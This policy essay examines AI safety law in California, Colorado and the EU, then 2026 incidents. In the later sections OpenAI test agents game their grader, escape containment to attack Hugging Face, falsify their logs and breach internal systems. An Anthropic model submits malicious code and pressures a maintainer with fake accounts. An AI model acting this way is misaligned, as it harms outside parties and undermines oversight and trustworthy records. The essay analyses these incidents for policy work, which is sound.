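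A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it will do about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

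Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the report covers matters such as the model's capabilities and intended uses, and large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the risks from using models inside the company. These assessments are not made public. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they remove.

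Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

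A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, including for failing to follow their own frameworks.

| Proposal in the California Report | Outcome in SB 53 |
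|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety, security and testing | Adopted, mainly for large developers |
| Disclosure of how companies acquire training data | Left out, though a separate 2024 law covers some of it |
| Disclosure of how people use models across the economy | Left out |
| Safe harbour for outside researchers | Left out |
| Independent assessment | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used it |
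| Wider whistleblower protection | Adopted for some employees, but not contractors |
| Incident reports from developers and the public | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
| Agency power to widen the definition | Left out |
| Thresholds that do not rely on compute alone | Partly adopted, by adding company revenue |
| Regular updating of thresholds | Partly adopted: an agency recommends changes and the legislature decides |

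The law was therefore much stronger on disclosure by companies than on verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would eventually have required independent audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower clause to cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer in another team who notices a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of illegal conduct, a limitation the governor's experts had wanted to avoid.

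The revenue test has a similar weakness. It spares start-ups expensive paperwork, but a small company could train a very capable model without having to publish a safety framework.

### The law's first year

SB 53 quickly led companies to publish compliance documents. Anthropic, for example, published a framework in December 2025, just before the rules took effect. The law turned the voluntary promise companies made at Seoul into a legal duty for those it covers.

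Within weeks a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by violating its own safety commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. One benefit of disclosure is that outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised. But critics can more easily show that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one, so the law may encourage vagueness.

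SB 53's incident reporting requirement failed its first major test in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Days later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger the law either (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

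This result is unsurprising given the definition. A loss of control counts only if somebody is physically hurt, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, but it requires a materially greater catastrophic risk, and whether that requirement was met is debatable. The legislature followed the expert group's advice to start with a narrow definition but did not adopt the suggestion to let an agency widen it, so closing even an obvious gap requires a new bill.

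Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original draft. SB 1047 would probably have covered more incidents. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and the failure of a critical control, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. SB 1047 might still not have prevented the attack, since its duty to take reasonable care would have left the details of a secure test to the developer.

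The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of the incidents companies report each year, starting in January 2027. The law exempts the individual reports from public records requests, so nearly a year after the rules took effect, outsiders have the companies' own frameworks and transparency reports but no official count of incidents.

### The suit against OpenAI

California's most prominent action against an AI company in 2026 rests on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53. The unfair competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so the state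 could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under it, but the complaint's opening account concerns unsafe testing and misleading promises.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, and court orders to stop those practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. The maximum fine under SB 53 is 400 times as large, so the court orders may matter more to OpenAI than these penalties.

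The investigation also uncovered information that the disclosure law had not made public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta's office had served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says that OpenAI responded mostly with public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. If so, even the subpoena has given the state only part of the information the company has.

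No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes a response from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is common to the industry, that is a reason to require incident reports from every developer, because a lawsuit against one company will not show how often the others lose control of their agents.

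The California Report had anticipated this. Bommasani and colleagues observed that courts apply general law when a new technology has no clear rules, as they did after the Morris worm. They described litigation as reactive and piecemeal. It can force a company to hand over documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### Objections from industry

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI's main complaint in 2025 was duplication, and it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. But OpenAI's federal testing agreement was voluntary. The company could leave it, and the agency had no power to make OpenAI act on a worrying test result.

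A related objection is that a company may have to follow different rules in every state. This has become more pressing now that New York and Illinois have their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, though that helps only once such a rule exists.

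Some commenters on the draft California Report thought its comparisons were unfair. They said AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models, which tobacco companies never did. Others worried about trade secrets and the cost of reporting. The group answered that companies already produce much of the information for their own use and can give sensitive details to the government privately.

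A constitutional objection is harder to answer. American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the required information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A developer's name and its model's release date plainly meet that standard. But assessing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe requires judgement, and experts disagree, so a company might argue that the state is forcing it to express an opinion.

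### Whether disclosure is enough

The law's defenders present it as a direct response to the evidence dilemma. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that SB 53 aims to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. They want the state to rely on companies' technical expertise while gaining the ability to check the companies' claims. Ziosi's co-authors include Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, and Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who helped lead the California Report. The group knows the subject well, but some members are judging an approach they designed.

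The case for starting with disclosure is reasonable up to a point. Nobody in 2025 could say with confidence which restrictions would make advanced AI safer. A government that makes companies explain their precautions can learn which ones work before requiring them of everyone. If the published frameworks turn out to be useless, the law will have created some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a badly designed ban could have held back useful products for years.

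But even with better information, the state still has to decide what to do. Suppose a developer reports that its new model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards are weak. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the release. The Attorney General can act if the company has lied, failed to report or broken its own framework, but an honest company whose framework allows the release has complied with the law.

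The law comes closest to an if-then commitment by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. A company that has promised to withhold a dangerous model can be fined for releasing it. However, the company chooses the danger level and the response, and it can change both as long as it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is also very small for a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. At $1 million per violation, it is at most 0.2% of that revenue. SB 1047 would have tied the penalty to the cost of the model.

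SB 53 therefore postpones the harder half of the dilemma, which is choosing what to require once a danger is known. Waiting can be sensible if the evidence arrives in time and legislators are ready to use it. The law's first year gives some reason to doubt that the evidence will arrive in time, because the July attack fell outside the reporting rules. To be ready to use the evidence, California could decide some responses in advance. For instance, it might require a developer whose agents break into an outside company to suspend similar tests until an independent reviewer has approved the developer's containment.

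Ziosi and colleagues agree that SB 53 should not be the "final chapter". They want California to build up its capacity for independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Their proposals would strengthen the kind of checking that the legislature left out in 2025.

OpenAI now wants a stronger law too. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information, which would include the attack on Hugging Face. The definition would not clearly cover an attack confined to the developer's own systems, and the state alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level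 access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls. A legislature that wants early warning would have reason to make these internal failures reportable as well, because they can reveal weak containment before anyone outside the company is harmed.

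## Colorado and the European Union: early laws rewritten

In 2024, Colorado and the European Union went further than California, which settled for disclosure in 2025. They passed laws on how companies must manage the risks of AI used in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Legislators rewrote both laws in 2026, before those duties took effect. The two cases test the 2026 Report's claim that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules.

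### Colorado's 2024 Act and its replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and healthcare. Organisations using them would have had to manage the risks (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026) and carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The Act also imposed what DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes as an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so a company could not simply wait for a complaint.

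Attempts to amend the Act failed in 2025, but legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court. The state's attorney general said he would not enforce the Act that summer while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 27 April 2026, the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed the replacement 17 days later, so the 2024 Act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

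The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. A company must tell people that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. That person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a review by a trained human with authority to change the decision, but the company only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act contained similar rights, but legislators dropped its impact assessments and its duty to prevent discrimination.

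Suppose a large landlord's screening software rejects applicants from one ethnic group unusually often. The 2024 Act would have required the landlord to look for such a pattern. Under the new law, each rejected applicant gets an explanation, but nobody has to compare the applicants. Existing law against discrimination still applies, and the new law lets courts divide the blame between the software's developer and the company that used it. But nobody can sue over the pattern until somebody notices it. Colorado therefore gave up the part of its law that was most likely to produce evidence about discrimination and that supporters of evidence-seeking policy would have most wanted to keep.

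Companies must keep records for three years, and the attorney general must report on enforcement each January from 2028. The reports will give the number of lawsuits and warnings, which is a poor measure of how often automated decisions are unfair. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. For most violations, a company will have 60 days to fix the problem before the state can sue. The grace period and the reporting duty both expire in 2030.

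The legislators responsible spoke mainly of balance and cost. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and said, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time." State senate president James Coleman called the new version "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. According to Colorado House Democrats, many of the new version's provisions came from a task force convened by the governor, which had worked for six months.

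### What the European Union postponed

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was due to apply in stages. Its strictest ordinary duties concern high-risk systems and cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and changed the start date.

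| Subject | Original rule | Rule after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
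| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers ensure a sufficient level | Employers support its development, with no guaranteed level |
| AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Same date |

Missing technical standards were the main official reason for the longest delays. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust. A harmonised standard turns such a requirement into steps that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check, and a company that follows the standard can presume that it complies. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what counts as robust, and it may get this wrong. The legislators wrote in the recitals, the opening paragraphs that give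 a law's reasons, that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

The European Commission caused some of the delay itself. When it proposed the changes in 2025, it listed the problems as missing guidance, missing standards, and delays in naming authorities and assessment bodies. It then missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026), this was the Commission's second missed deadline, and several member states had still not chosen an enforcement body.

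The postponement will leave some systems exempt even after it ends. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market at the starting date only if its provider later changes the design significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A recruitment program launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but its maker can now keep selling it without complying unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

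Other changes make it easier to collect evidence. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. But it doesn't require anyone to look for bias, so its value depends on how many companies choose to.

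The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. California's SB 53 gives no official a comparable power to block a model.

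### Why compute thresholds age

Bengio and colleagues give the threshold based on training compute as an example of a rule that later developments made outdated. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the EU's threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the provider must test the model against attack, protect it and report serious incidents.

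Such a threshold misses gains from what Bengio and colleagues call "inference-time scaling", in which a model generates intermediate steps before its final answer. These gains have been especially large in mathematics, software engineering and science.

The EU's threshold counts the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it, and a rough calculation shows how large the second can be for a single answer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations, while an answer that follows 50,000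 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶, or 100 times as many. The second answer may be far better, but the training total is the same. Any extra training that teaches the model to reason at length does count, so the threshold misses only part of the gain.

The threshold is also becoming too broad. It reflects the technology of 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. The cost of training a leading model grows about 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold in about 22 months. A threshold set to cover the few most advanced models of 2023 will therefore cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

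Correcting either fault would worsen the other. Raising the threshold would free ordinary models from duties meant for the most advanced ones, but it would also exempt more models that owe their ability to long reasoning. Lowering it would have the opposite effects. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. That requires reliable tests of capability, and compute became a popular measure largely because such tests were lacking. Training with more compute still improves models, so the threshold remains useful as a first filter.

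The EU had prepared for this problem by letting the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that is much faster than amending the Act itself. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer. Experts and governments had urged an update, but by April the Commission had not committed to one. The July amendment preserved the Commission's power to act, and its 47 recitals do not mention the threshold.

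### New evidence, poor preparation or politics

Legislators changed these laws mostly for reasons other than learning that the rules were wrong, so the revisions give little support to the case for waiting.

New evidence best explains the EU's ban on systems that make sexual images without consent, which made the law stricter. The legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps since they passed the original Act, but did not wait for systematic figures on how common the harm was. Some evidence also supported softening the duty on staff knowledge of AI, because the duty had applied since February 2025 and companies could describe what it cost them. No such experience existed for the high-risk duties. The recitals discuss the cost and difficulty of complying with those duties but cite no finding that they would fail to protect people.

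Poor preparation accounts for most of the European delay. This problem differs from the evidence dilemma, because a government can understand a danger well and still fail to train inspectors. But the two can overlap. Measures of AI systems' capabilities and effects are still immature, and a committee cannot easily write a standard for robustness if researchers disagree about how to measure it. Some standards may therefore be late because the science is weak, though the recitals contain no explanation for the delay. The guidelines were also late. According to Digital Watch, officials told Euractiv that they needed time to take in stakeholders' comments.

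Colorado may repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. Its attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to issue rules on what companies must explain to people and how human review should work. The law takes effect the same day, so companies could receive the final rules with no time to prepare. Implementation is a common weak point. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 45 US federal requirements on AI. Using public records, the reviewers could confirm that agencies had carried out a given requirement in fewer than 40% of cases.

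Political and commercial pressure explains more of what happened in Colorado. Many technology companies had said that the 2024 Act would drive businesses out of the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, and the lawsuit put Colorado's in doubt. The court's order cannot have started the revision, because the task force had begun work months earlier and Polis had been uneasy from the beginning. Goodwin also mentions the EU institutions' May 2026 agreement to delay their own law. That agreement came too late to have prompted the task force, though the Commission's proposal was public by then.

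Objections from industry can be informative, since companies know best what a rule will cost them, but companies have less reason to find out what harm it would prevent. In Colorado, the people who might have benefited were job applicants and tenants, most of whom would never have known that software had turned them down. Legislators who revise a law in response to complaints will therefore hear more about its costs than its benefits.

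Technical developments gave a clearer reason to change the compute threshold than to change any other rule, and the Commission could also change it most quickly. Legislators nonetheless changed the high-risk duties first.

### Whether early laws become entrenched

Colorado replaced its Act two years after Polis signed it, and the EU amended its own Act less than two years after it entered into force. These quick changes suggest that early laws are not as hard to remove as the word "entrenching" implies.

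But both legislatures acted before the main duties began, when a law is easiest to change. A rule usually stays in place because some groups have an interest in keeping it. In Colorado, nobody had yet built a business on auditing high-risk systems, no company had spent years complying and come to prefer a rule that its smaller rivals could not afford, and no tenant had won a case under the Act. The two revisions are therefore little evidence of how easily a law could be changed after ten years in force.

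The European case also gives some support to the worry that flawed rules become entrenched. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has kept a bad rule and only delayed it. The amendment trimmed some duties and moved machinery to a separate regime, but most of the high-risk requirements remain. A postponement can even help a flawed rule survive by removing the deadline that had forced legislators to look at it.

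Colorado illustrates the opposite danger, that legislators will abandon an early law before anyone knows whether it works. The state learned that the 2024 Act was unpopular with companies and vulnerable in court, but not whether impact assessments reduce discrimination or what they cost in practice, because no company had to file one under the Act. It is therefore hard to call the replacement a correction, since no one had identified what the 2024 Act got wrong. The next legislature to consider such a rule will have hardly any more evidence than Colorado had in 2024.

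Governments also cannot assume that the parts of a law that produce information will outlast the rest. Colorado kept notice to the public and dropped the assessments, but Gaikwad and colleagues describe a federal example that went the other way. American agencies have had to list their uses of AI since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out, and its replacement in April 2025 removed both duties but kept the lists.

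A legislature could reduce both dangers by starting small. Colorado could have required impact assessments in a single field, such as hiring, for three years, and had the law expire unless legislators renewed it after seeing the results. The guaranteed trial period would allow time for any benefits to appear, and the expiry date would make the rule easier to remove if it turned out to be bad. Colorado has already used an expiry date for the 60-day grace period. The state would still need an independent study of the results, because otherwise the decision to renew would depend on the same complaints as before.

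These cases are only a partial guide to the 2026 Report's emerging risks, because both laws deal largely with automated decisions about people. Gaikwad and colleagues do apply the evidence dilemma to such decisions, for instance in public benefits and child welfare, and the problem has much the same structure there, but the stakes of delay differ. A court can compensate someone whom software unfairly refused a flat, and a company's records may show how often this happened. The harm from a biological attack would be irreversible, and there might be no earlier cases to study. EU law addresses risks of that kind through its rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce only since August 2026.

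## The 2026 agent incidents and the British parliamentary inquiry

If a government is slow to regulate hiring software, a court can still compensate people who were treated unfairly. Waiting too long could matter most for loss of control, because regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. Such a scenario requires long autonomous operation, which was "not yet feasible" because agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In one laboratory study, a model had copied what it was told were its own parameters to a new server. But models could not reliably complete key real-world steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to obtain computing power. A dangerous system would also have to combine several abilities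 over a long period.

The writers still thought that governments might have to prepare well in advance. They could not say what should trigger compulsory safeguards, because researchers find it hard to judge how capable a model must be before the chance of it undermining control warrants them. An if-then commitment on loss of control would therefore lack a clear trigger.

The evidence for this judgement runs only to November 2025, about seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In that time, the length of task agents can complete would double at the rate given in the Report, and more than triple at METR's newer rate.

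### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 8 July OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models, including an internal one that the company calls highly persistent. The test's developers had unintentionally included impossible tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but these agents noticed one another and set up a shared message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

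The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

As a group, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A test of one agent at a time, such as METR's time horizon, would not measure what agents can achieve together.

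The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own activity. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. If agents improve at this, investigators will have less reliable records after the next incident, so a government that waits to learn more could end up with worse evidence.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The datasets lacked a small part of the agents' activity. There was also so much material that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders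 in again. They say this worry affected some drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

The later compromise came on 19 July. According to an OpenAI account quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers. They also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

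In another incident that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its findings in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said no harm had resulted.

When the researchers replayed the scenario, they told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not make it attack less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a task.

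Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The institute's results don't show whether the models had become safer or better at recognising a test.

The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it gives little evidence of how the model would behave with them on, and it does not show that the model could escape from a closed environment. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

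Collecting evidence can be dangerous. The body Britain set up to test AI models exposed an outsider to an attack during testing. A law that requires more testing would also need rules on how testers, including public bodies, contain the models they test.

### Why neither incident was a loss of control

People have used "loss of control" in several senses. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, which seems to mean that the agents did things OpenAI had not allowed. California's disclosure law counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. Bengio and colleagues define it by whether anyone could regain control and at what cost.

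| Condition in the 2026 Report | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Agents have opportunities to do harm | Met: OpenAI's isolation failed |
| They carry out long plans | Partly met: hundreds of agents coordinated for several days |
| They evade oversight | Partly met: some falsified small parts of their records |
| They keep operating despite attempts to stop them | Not shown: activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended |
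| Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Not met |

The Mythos 5 incident was further from the definition, since the institute was running the model and had given it internet access.

The July attack made part of the February judgement out of date. Agents had often been unable to adapt to unexpected obstacles, but those in the attack spent days looking for ways round them, with help from hundreds of other agents. They were trying to get a good score, and nothing in the investigators' core findings suggests that escaping human control was a goal in itself. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "reward hacking", in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing what its developers intended.

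The circumstances were also unusual, because the test asked agents to hack, some of its tasks were impossible, and only a small minority of the agents launched used the message board. The attack is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would behave like this in ordinary work. It is much better evidence that a leading company's containment can fail, since one failure shows that. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. The researchers it cited did not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

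Experts who expect plenty of warning before a catastrophe can reasonably cite the July attack as evidence. The agents were clumsy, the damage was limited, and Axios called it a "warning shot". Governments that had waited until then to act had not yet suffered a disaster as a result. But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and agents that can falsify their records may give fewer visible warnings in future.

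### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI acted before anyone had fully explained the attack. On 18 August, eight days before the outside investigation appeared, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios covered the decision in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*.

In the second, broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. This incident was much smaller than the July attack, so the company had lowered the amount of evidence it needed before stopping.

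*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, one of the two remedies that the 2025 Report named and the 2026 executive summary left out. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

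Fast shutdown makes waiting safer because a company that can halt its agents at once can allow more activity while it gathers evidence. However, the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order. In July the agents had been using the message board for more than two days before the attack began. Faster shutdown would help little if staff took that long to notice a problem.

Both pauses were short and easy to reverse, which made them sensible responses to incomplete evidence. They were also voluntary. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to resume, and outsiders could not check whether eleven days had been enough. A rival that kept training would have gained on OpenAI, although Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

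### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI that automates AI research, and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems including the sample size and the framing of the questions.

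METR's October review of the next report covered a different danger, that models might pursue their own goals in high-stakes settings. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

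Whether the review justifies stronger safeguards depends on the burden of proof, as it did with biological weapons. A company that adds safeguards only once a danger has been shown could change nothing, but the review would be a reason for stronger safeguards under the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.

METR's reason for agreeing will also not last long. The argument that a model is safe mainly because it cannot do enough damage gets weaker with each more capable model. An argument based on good safeguards could remain valid for longer.

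In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after 15 July. If the length of task agents could complete doubled every four months, it would have nearly doubled in that time.

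On the same day, METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main estimate, which is public. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Within that range, a year's progress at the old rate would take between four and about nine months. METR also thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase.

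Those two speeds would leave a legislature with very different amounts of time, and the redactions prevent readers from judging which is more accurate. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that a lot is missing.

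According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but did not disclose how close that estimate was to two.

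### Whether evidence about risk should be public

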